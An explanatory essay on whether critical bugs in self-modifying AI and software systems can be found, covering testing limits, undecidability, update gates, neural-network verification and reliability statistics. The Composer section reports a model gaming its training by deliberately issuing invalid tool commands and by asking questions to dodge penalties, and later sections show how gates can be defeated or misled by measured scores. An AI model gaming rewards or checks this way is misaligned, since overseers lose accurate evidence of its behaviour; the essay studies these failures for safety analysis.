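# Testing and debugging self-modifying systems: can every critical bug be found?

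## What testing means when the system keeps changing

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Debugging means tracing a wrong result to its cause and removing that cause. Both practices developed for programs that stay the same until a programmer edits them. A self-modifying system's own operation changes its weights (the numbers that a neural network acquires in training), memory, instructions or code. Such systems range from factory software that retrains on new sensor data to coding assistants whose models change several times a day. A test result applies to the version that the testers ran, but users may be using another version by the time the result comes in. Whether people can find and fix every critical bug in such a system is an open question.

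### Faults, failures and critical bugs

Engineers of dependable computers settled most of the terms for describing bugs decades ago. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault, or bug, is a defect in the system that can cause a failure, and it may lie dormant until something activates it. A fault that has not yet caused a noticed failure is latent.

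A very small program shows the difference between a fault and a failure. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram searched through tiny Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a short table of rules) for ones that add 1 to a whole number. One of them, with three internal states, gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 14. At 15 it gives 20, and it fails again at every 16th number after that (31, 47 and so on). The fault was in the rule table from the start, but a tester who stopped at 14 would have seen only correct answers. A similar machine with four states works up to 62 and then gives 72 for 63. Among machines with two, three and four states, the bugs that take longest to appear first show up at 3, 15 and 63, so each extra state roughly quadruples how high a tester has to count to find them.

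Whether this fault is critical depends on what people use the output for, not on the rule table. A jump from 15 to 20 is a nuisance if the program numbers pages, but it could kill someone if the program counts doses in a drug pump. A critical bug is a fault that can cause death, very large loss or irreversible damage. Avižienis and colleagues' taxonomy defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, so a system can contain many faults and still be safe.

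### Testing, proof and Dijkstra's remark

Testing looks for failures by running the program. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. For one of the two-state adding machines, Wolfram obtained a proof by induction that covers all whole numbers, which testing individual numbers could never do. Monitoring checks a system in use after release and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. It can catch a fault only after the fault has begun to have effects, though with luck before they do much damage.

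The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in *The Humble Programmer* (1972) that testing can be very effective at showing that bugs are present, but "is hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Another of his lectures, *On the reliability of programs*, gives the arithmetic behind this. His university's computer multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying each of them once would take 2^40 seconds, or some 30,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but programmers still needed every one to be right, because they write in terms of variables and do not know in advance which values will turn up.

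Dijkstra concluded from this that testing is the only thing one can do as long as one treats a mechanism as a black box. The alternative is to look inside, and to build programs whose structure lets a person reason about all the cases together.

Dijkstra's remark needs some qualification. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay named after it, points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them. Wolfram's faulty adder has no bug if nobody can enter a number above 14, and fifteen tests prove it. Proofs can also be wrong. Cook (2008), in *Complementary validation*, recalls the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" about a piece of code, and suggests thinking about the probability of error instead of its possibility. No general procedure can determine, for every program,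 whether it meets its specification, a limit in principle known as undecidability. Dijkstra's remark still holds for systems with very many possible inputs, which include nearly all those that could do serious harm. Testing alone cannot establish with certainty that such systems are free of bugs, but well-founded confidence is still possible.

### What a tester has to know

A specification states what the system should do, precisely enough to judge its behaviour. Wolfram observes that without one there are no bugs, since every program does exactly what it does. A specification need not be complete, and can be a single prohibition, such as that the program must never run forever. It can also be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described its function badly.

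Somebody or something, which testers call the test oracle, then has to check each result against the specification. William Howden, in a 1981 passage quoted on the testing site DevelopSense, describes the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, such as a table, a hand calculation or a simulation. Ordinary arithmetic is enough for the adder, but many programs have no such convenient check. In those cases, Barr, Harman and colleagues write in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a human has to decide whether the behaviour was correct. This limits how far testing scales, because a computer can produce a million test inputs overnight and no team can read all the outputs the next morning.

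One partial remedy is metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs of two runs instead of judging one. If a program labels a photograph "cat", it should give the same label when the photograph is tilted slightly. Nobody has to label the photograph beforehand, but a program that wrongly answers "dog" both times will pass.

Testers also need to know how people will use the system. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) define the operational profile as the set of inputs a program receives in operation and their relative frequencies. If 15 comes up once in a million uses, the adder will look very reliable. Their simplest model assumes that neither the software nor its operational profile changes, and the expected number of failures grows in proportion to running time. Their two other models cover software under repair, but the profile still stays fixed, and the software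 changes only when somebody tries to correct a fault after a failure. A system that rewrites parts of itself in response to its users fits none of the three models, because it also changes when nothing has failed.

### A cat that the network calls a dog

Suppose the program is a neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and it labels a cat as a dog. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses this case to show where conventional bug fixing stops working. A programmer could look for the entry in the adder's rule table that causes the error at 15, but the network has no such entry. Its behaviour comes from many weights, which training adjusted automatically to get as many training pictures right as possible, and nobody knows what the individual weights mean. The defect is spread through the network, and testers know it only by the pictures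 that trigger it. This makes it much harder to follow Dijkstra and look inside the program instead of treating it as a black box.

The specification is also incomplete, because no formula separates all cats from all dogs. Developers write down the parts they can. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) keep the ordinary definition of a bug as behaviour inconsistent with the specification. One property they specify is that very small changes to an input should not change the answer. In their example of a violation, a network is more than 99 percent confident that a picture shows a sloth, but after imperceptible noise is added, it is more than 99 percent confident that the picture shows a race car. This property is precise enough to test, and in some cases to prove, but it covers only part of what people want. A network could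 satisfy it perfectly and still misclassify a cat as a dog, provided it gave the same wrong answer for every slightly altered copy of the picture.

Errors also become a matter of degree. The network gives each label a probability and outputs the most likely one. It will label a cat "dog" whether it gives that label a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent, though the second mistake is much worse. Testing across many pictures measures how often the network errs. Wiesbrock argues that one misclassified picture does not show that the system is defective, and that an error in one case out of 10,000 may be quite satisfactory.

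The error rate, however, depends on the mix of pictures. Wiesbrock supposes a network that gets 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs right, and a developer who has promised 90 percent overall. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent. Another, with 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86 percent and rejects the system. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the network gets 90.7 percent right. Both testers checked the answers correctly, but their samples did not match the operational profile.

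This statistical reading is reasonable for classifying pets but harder to accept for critical bugs. Kohli and colleagues, writing about autonomous systems, note that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable where a single mistake may have large consequences. A vehicle can perform excellently on average and still fail to brake on one input. Individual faults therefore still matter in a trained network, even though nobody can trace them to a line of code.

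### What changes, and how fast

All of that applies to a network that doesn't change. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development and use, separated by acceptance tests. They count every modification during use as maintenance, and maintenance as development, so by their definitions a self-modifying system never finishes development. Their definition of maintenance also involves an outside agent, such as a repairman or someone who reloads the software remotely, but a self-modifying system may not need one.

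The slowest form is periodic retraining, in which engineers collect new data, train a new version and swap it in. Manufacturers commonly need this. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse on the old ones still in operation. Machine-learning researchers call this decline forgetting, and software testers would call it a regression, because something that worked before a change fails after it. There was often too much old sensor data to store and retrain on in full. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives. Vendors have begun to sell similar functions, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes one from MVTec that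 adapts factory vision models to changing production.

Weight updates during use are faster and rarer. The clearest public case is Tab, the model in Cursor's AI code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Training rewards suggestions that users accept and penalises those they reject. In the article's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25 and making no suggestion scores 0, so the expected reward for a suggestion is positive exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor took between 1.5 and 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

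Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new version as often as every five hours, which would be about 1,750 a year. Each version must pass a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects a change before it takes effect. Here the gate is a set of evaluations that check for significant regressions. Two faults still developed. At first, the training process discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail by issuing an invalid command, and it learned to do so on purpose. The team began to count such commands as bad results. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose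 reward for code it did not write. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward rule. In both cases the defect was in the procedure that updates the model, so an earlier version could have passed its tests. This account comes from Cursor itself and can only include the faults that Cursor found.

Stored memories and instructions change faster still, and this is probably the kind of self-modification most people have encountered. ChatGPT has kept notes about its users between conversations since 2024, and coding agents commonly read a file of project instructions that they can also add to. The weights stay the same, but the text the model receives changes, and its behaviour can change as a result. A new note can affect the next conversation, usually without a release or a gate, and every user ends up with a slightly different system. A developer can test the model with an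 empty memory or sample notes, but not with the notes it will later write about a particular customer.

Agents that rewrite their own code are mostly found in research, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding agent that edits its own program and tests the results. The most extreme version would be an AI that trains a more powerful successor without human help. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe growing belief in November 2026 that AI companies are very close to building one, with the earliest guesses for the following summer. They do not report that anyone has done so.

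For now, most widely used models are frozen between releases. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called their own practice unusual and said that most other providers released a new model only every few months. The gaps have since shortened. Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. Testers can still examine a frozen version, even if it is soon out of date, but the memory and instructions around it may keep changing.

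### Four questions in one

The question whether every critical bug can be found runs together several that may have different answers.

1. Can people find every critical bug at all, by any method and with as much time as they like? For a small adder they can. For a network with a partial specification, it is not even clear what a complete list of bugs would contain.
2. Can they find each one before it does serious harm? Accident investigators find bugs too, when it is too late for the victims.
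3. Can they do it again after each change? A five-hour release cycle leaves a few hours at most for checking each version, and a memory that changes in mid-conversation leaves none.
4. Can they fix a bug without creating another? A correction to the adder alters a line or two of its rule table. Retraining a network to recognise one cat shifts weights that it also uses for other pictures.

Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A proof could settle the first for one frozen version but stop applying after the next update. A good monitor with a quick shutdown might prevent most serious harm even if nobody has listed the system's faults. A team could also find every bug promptly and still make no progress if each repair introduced a new one.

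## What mathematical proof can and cannot settle

Proof is the obvious way to show that no critical bug is left, since testing can rarely cover every input. But some questions about programs have no general method for answering them, and many of the others take too long to answer.

### No checker works for every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does, such as whether it will ever print the letter X. It doesn't cover questions about the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which an algorithm can answer by counting. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer a question about behaviour correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies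 this to AI. Some agents will eventually take an action outside their permitted set and others never will, so no algorithm can sort all agents correctly.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it is safe. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed, and let "safe" mean giving a correct answer to every request, so that a program that hangs is unsafe. Take any program A and build a new one that runs A, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like a program known to be safe. The new program is safe if A finishes and unsafe if A runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. If hanging counts as safe, the same argument works with a program known to be unsafe in place of the safe one.

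The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as Wolfram's proof by induction for a two-state adding machine.

### A candidate that runs its own gate

A similar limit applies to gates. A gate is sound if it accepts no bad change, and complete if it rejects no good one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete if it must handle every possible program and always reach a decision.

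They use a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. A change is good if it raises the score.

1. The current program outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Someone proposes a candidate to replace it. When the candidate starts, it runs the gate's code on this very proposal.
3. If the gate accepts the proposal, the candidate outputs 0. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1.
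4. Suppose the gate accepts. The candidate then scores 0, which is no improvement, so the gate is not sound.
5. Suppose the gate rejects. The candidate would then have scored 1, so the gate has turned away a real improvement and is not complete.

The candidate has to contain a description of itself, and a standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their version has the advantage of producing a specific program on which a given gate fails. They show that the result still holds if the gate is randomized and may err up to a third of the time, or if it only has to find one good change among many proposals. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the program that defeats it harder to construct, but that program still exists, and anyone who sees enough acceptances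 and rejections can learn to predict the gate. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human, because a human is not an algorithm that always halts.

Real updates rarely contain a copy of their own gate, so the construction is a worst case. Milder versions do occur. Composer, for example, needed only trial and error to learn its invalid commands.

A gate can be sound, for instance by rejecting every change, or complete, by accepting every change, but it cannot be both. For critical bugs soundness matters far more, since rejecting an improvement loses some progress, while accepting a fault could kill people. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical design, is sound and still allows change because it rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many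 real improvements, because a computer can list all the improvements that have a proof but not all the real ones.

### What a time limit restores

Practical gates run each candidate for a fixed number of steps, count it as a failure if it hasn't finished by then, and look at a limited number of candidates, so they don't need to determine what a program would do if it could run forever. Moser and colleagues prove that under these limits a search can be sound and still always find an improvement if the candidates include one, by running them all. The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem, because the whole search takes longer than the time allowed for any one candidate. A candidate that starts running the search inside itself therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

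This guarantee covers only the score that the gate measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time and the true score falls every time. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
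| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the five updates speeds up one task and breaks another. The gate accepts them all, and the system ends up failing half the tasks it could originally do. This happens even though nobody has tried to deceive the gate and no program refers to itself. An ordinary regression test with the same time limit would also miss the failures, because the system had never completed the broken tasks within that limit.

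A longer test would expose the loss at once, so Moser and colleagues recommend a small time budget for each round and occasionally a larger one. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the updates adapt to that schedule. If one of the broken tasks is critical, the longer test may come too late, since people will already have been using the faulty version.

### Whether a certificate survives the next update

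Engineers who have verified the current version of a system may want an algorithm that tells them in advance whether the next version will also be safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Whether the rule leaves a program's safety status unchanged is again a question about behaviour. If the rule leaves it unchanged for some programs but not for others, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can answer the question for every program.

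Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even given that the current one is. If so, only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing could be given lasting certification, and the paper equates such systems with narrow AI.

This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update rule produces a program that answers only the input 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. An engineer who knows that the current version is safe can predict, without any computation, that the updated version will be unsafe. The only thing no algorithm can determine is whether the program was safe before the update.

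For other update rules the conclusion is correct. Suppose "safe" means answering question A properly, and the new version will answer A the way the old one answered question B. A certificate about A gives no information about B, and no algorithm can work out the answer to B for every program. So whether a certificate still holds after an update depends on the update rule, which developers have some freedom to choose. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system limited to a small set of permitted changes can escape the theorem, but it loses some capacity to improve.

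Another option is to stop the system after every change and verify it again before it resumes. If it keeps running during the check, people use a version that nobody has finished checking. Stopping is easy for a factory model that engineers retrain once a month, but much less practical for an assistant that writes notes to itself mid-conversation.

Repeated testing is a weaker substitute for repeated proof. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that is tested on inputs 0 to 10 in round 10, 0 to 11 in round 11, and so on. In each round it answers every tested input correctly and every later one wrongly, so it passes every round but is always faulty. It resembles a version of Wolfram's adder whose fault moves beyond the tested inputs each round.

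### From "no universal checker" to "no safe system"

These theorems do not rule out certifying a general, self-modifying system. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a whole-number solution, but some equations, such as x + 2 = 5, are easy to solve. Gumbau Mezquita also says that the results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

Melo and colleagues argue that although a checker that must handle arbitrary AIs will fail on some, engineers can build a particular AI from parts they have already proved safe. Their simplest design is a filter, in which a judge program inspects every output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a harmless, pre-approved one instead. This works with any model that is certain to finish its computation. An ordinary feed-forward network always finishes because it performs a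 fixed number of additions and multiplications.

Suppose a neural network chooses the dose for a drug pump, and a filter of this kind reduces any dose above a safe maximum to that maximum. Even if the network retrains every night and its behavior changes, the pump will never exceed the maximum, provided that no update can alter the filter. This guarantee covers only overdoses, though, and a dose that is too small could also kill a patient.

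The judge is usually the hard part to write. Checking for a maximum dose takes one line of code, but nobody has written a program that recognises every piece of harmful advice. Agents are a further problem because they call a model repeatedly and may never finish. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, proposes a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. The question then becomes decidable in principle, but a judge that checks one output at a time could still miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

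Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine gives no guarantee about all possible finite machines, and that checking even one may take impossibly long. The first objection matters little to developers, who need certificates only for the versions they will run. The second is serious. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, around 10^44, but no computer can go through them all.

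Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that every supervisor is self-modifying, so the argument does not cover a frozen one. The argument also does not account for how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, points out that nobody needs to trust a language model that writes proofs, because a conventional proof checker can verify the proofs independently.

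That suggests a design that none of these theorems rules out. Engineers start with a version they have proved safe. The gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the new version is also safe and keeps the gate intact. By induction, every later version is safe. Such a system will reject many good changes for lack of a proof, and nobody knows how far it could improve under that restriction. The design is harder to achieve if changes may also rewrite the gate, because the system must then prove things about its successor's reasoning. Moser and colleagues mention research on the logical obstacles to such proofs.

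### Adding up the risk of a million updates

Few gates in use demand proofs. Most are classifiers that measure features of a proposed change, such as its test results, and accept it if the measurements look good enough. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many improvements such a gate can let through while keeping the total risk within a budget. Each update carries a small chance that the gate will accept an unsafe change, and these chances add up. As the number of updates grows, the gate has to be stricter on each one, so it also rejects more safe changes.

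Suppose the gate gives every proposed change a score. The scores of unsafe changes follow a bell curve around 0 and those of safe changes a bell curve around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The system will go through a million updates, and its total risk budget is 1. The best policy is to spread the budget evenly, so each time the gate may accept an unsafe change with a probability of one in a million. Only one in a million values on a bell curve lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the centre, so the gate has to set its threshold at 4.75. A safe change starts from an average of 1 and must still reach that threshold. Its chance of acceptance is

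Φ(−4.75 + 1) ≈ 0.000087,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Over a million updates this comes to about 87 accepted improvements. No cleverer use of the same scores can beat that figure. It grows slowly, too: Scrivens calculates about 33 improvements for ten thousand updates, so a hundred times as many updates yield less than three times as many improvements.

Even 87 is a high estimate, because it assumes that all million proposals are safe. A budget of 1 is also very loose for critical bugs. If all the proposals were unsafe, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63 percent. With a budget of 0.01, the same formula gives about two improvements in a million updates.

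The result depends heavily on how well the scores separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If the two curves were three standard deviations apart instead of one, the gate could accept about 40,000 improvements on the original budget. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical control systems, which would allow fewer than two improvements.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The gate gives a yes-or-no verdict on each change, and safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any score a safe change can get is also possible for an unsafe one. Scrivens lists cases where this fails, for example when developers restrict updates to a region they have already verified.

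Scrivens describes a gate based on proofs that starts from a version with a known safety margin. The gate uses a mathematical limit on how fast behaviour can change as the weights change, and it accepts any update that stays close enough to the starting version for the margin to hold. Scrivens credits it with about 500,000 improvements in a million updates at zero risk, but the 500,000 comes from assuming that the gate accepts half of all proposals.

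In a test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the acceptance rate was 35 percent. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens tried 50 random changes within the permitted distance and all were safe, but so were 92 of 100 changes outside it. The limit on how fast behaviour can change was itself estimated from random probes and multiplied by five for caution, so the claim of zero risk is only as reliable as that estimate. Across four network designs, between 2 and 12 update steps fitted within the permitted distance, so a system that kept changing would soon need a new proof from a new starting point.

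The comparison also overstates how fundamentally proofs and statistics differ. Like a classifier, the proof-based gate accepts or rejects each change, using only the change's distance from the starting version. It avoids the limit because no changes within a certain distance are unsafe, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there. A classifier that used the same distance would avoid the limit too. The proof adds a reason to believe that there are no unsafe changes within that distance.

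### Proofs about one trained network

Rice's theorem does not rule out checking a single frozen feed-forward network, because the network always finishes and someone could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many inputs. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and their possible combinations far outnumber the multiplications in Dijkstra's example. Verification tools therefore work with whole ranges of inputs at once.

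A network with two neurons can show the method. It reads a sensor value x between −1 and 1 and sets a dose. The "plus" neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The "minus" neuron outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The dose is the sum of the two outputs, and the specification is that it must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest technique, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest values that each part can take. With x between −1 and 1, the plus and minus neurons each lie between 0 and 1, so the technique bounds their sum between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails, even though the network is safe. The two neurons are never active together, so the real maximum is 1. Interval bounds don't account for this because they treat each neuron separately.

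Splitting the range at 0 fixes this. For x from −1 to 0, the plus neuron is 0 and the minus neuron is at most 1, so the dose is at most 1. For x from 0 to 1, the minus neuron is 0 and the plus neuron is at most 1, so the dose is again at most 1. Together, these two calculations prove the limit for all of the infinitely many sensor values from −1 to 1.

Splitting can double the number of cases with each neuron, because each neuron of this type is either active or inactive. A network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Good tools avoid checking most of these by computing tighter bounds, which settle many cases together. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, because finding an input that violates the specification is an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, in this case by running the network on the input and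 looking at the result, but finding a solution can be very hard. A fast general method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the annual competition for verification tools that shows why verification can be hard. The benchmark turns logic puzzles into neural networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them, which is an NP-complete problem. The network has one input per variable. One output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and another becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. An input can bring the "conditions" output to 1 while the other stays at 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that was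 fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Worst cases are not typical, however, and four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables.

The field is growing. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools took part a year later. The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner. "Settled" means the tool either proved the property or found an input that violates it.

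| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | The class stays the same for a region around a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
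| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of 150,528 pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty depends on a network's operations as well as its size. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, but transformers, the type of network that language models use, contain operations for which good bounds are harder to find. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer cases. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with a known violation, and a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well.

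Most of these properties are narrow. Each VGG16 proof covers one photograph and small alterations to it. Proofs that cover a wide range of situations exist for much smaller networks. The ACAS Xu networks, which give aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions, have five inputs and 13,000 parameters. In one group of benchmarks, the property to be proved is safety across every state that a controlled machine can be in, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. The sentence classifiers work on the output of a larger language model, which the proofs do not cover. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, the property was false. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model on which Scrivens has also run experiments, has 7.6 billion parameters, about 55 times as many as VGG16.

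Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one that labels 84 percent of its test images correctly and is proven stable on 66 percent under pixel changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labels 57 percent correctly and is proven stable on 35 percent.

The tools contain bugs too. The competition's organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported verdicts from one early-stage tool, 94 from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. Rounding also causes errors. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a verdict on a borderline case can change with the software version. The organisers eventually want to require a proof that a separate program can check whenever a tool declares a property true.

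### What an update does to a proof

In this competition, a verification tool receives a network, a time limit, and a written condition that links inputs to outputs. Without the condition, there is nothing to prove. It must be precise, such as "The label stays the same for every image within this distance of this photograph." Wiesbrock's example showed that "Every cat gets the label cat" is not precise enough. A proof therefore rules out only the failures that somebody thought of and managed to write down, so a critical bug can remain even after every proof succeeds.

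A proof about a network's weights may no longer hold after an update changes them. In the two-neuron example, the dose was the sum of the two neurons' outputs. If retraining multiplies the plus neuron's contribution by 1.6, the maximum dose rises to 1.6 and violates the specification, even though the earlier proof was correct.

One proof can sometimes cover many updates in advance. The two neurons are never active together, so the largest dose cannot exceed the larger of their two multipliers. Any update that keeps both multipliers at 1.5 or below is therefore safe, and a gate can check this by comparing each multiplier with 1.5. The distance rule that Scrivens tested on GPT-2 does the same for a large network, where it is much harder to find a limit that is both correct and wide enough to be useful.

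Otherwise someone has to verify the new version from scratch. This was a burden long before machine learning. Donaldson recounts that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, needed about a person-year to redo their proofs after adding one feature. The competition allows up to six hours of computing for each group of properties, which is longer than the five hours between some releases of Composer, although more machines would shorten the computing time.

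AI has made proofs much easier to write. Donaldson describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof, and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof-checking language new to Donaldson. Donaldson and colleagues have since started Keystone, a project to build verified software for running language models. That should help with the conventional code around a model's weights, where people can usually say what the program ought to do. For the weights themselves, the main obstacles are computing time and the lack of a specification. Even if proofs can be written faster, people still have to define what counts as a harmful answer.

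## How much testing it takes to show that a failure is rare

Without a proof, engineers have to run the system and count failures. A long run without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't show that no faults remain. Halving that bound takes twice as many failure-free tests, so showing that failures are very rare takes an enormous number of tests. After an update, engineers may also have to restart the count from zero.

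### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and testers draw n inputs at random from its operational profile. Each test goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−np). The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Its probability drops to 5 percent when

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

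After n tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 3 in 1,000, and a million give 3 in a million. The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all n tests less than one time in 20. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

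*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real use of this arithmetic. A power company wanted to show that the software for shutting down its nuclear reactor would fail on no more than one emergency in 1,000. The company had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies, and 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure would give 99 percent confidence that the software met this target. The target was modest because the reactor had other safeguards, including a simple backup system without software.

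The rule holds only if the tests follow the operational profile and are independent of each other, the oracle recognises every failure, and the system does not change during testing.

### A million years on test

One failure in 1,000 emergencies is far too many for equipment that people depend on every second. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that may fail with a probability of only 10^-9 during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10^10 hours on average before it failed. The two NASA engineers calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure:

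| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short to be convincing, because one failure is very little data. By the rule of three, a test would have to run without failure for about three times as long to give 95 percent confidence.

The target is so strict because there are so many aircraft. A slightly looser requirement for critical aircraft systems is 10^-9 failures per hour. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

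Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each was expensive equipment. Simulation has since made copies much cheaper. A million simulated copies would complete 10^10 hours of testing in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this, but note that the doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle can be trusted. If the oracle never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for, contrary to the common belief that they had set a fixed limit.

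Some systems take less time to test because they act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could show that a program with one input a day meets the same target in about 16 months, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't save time in this way.

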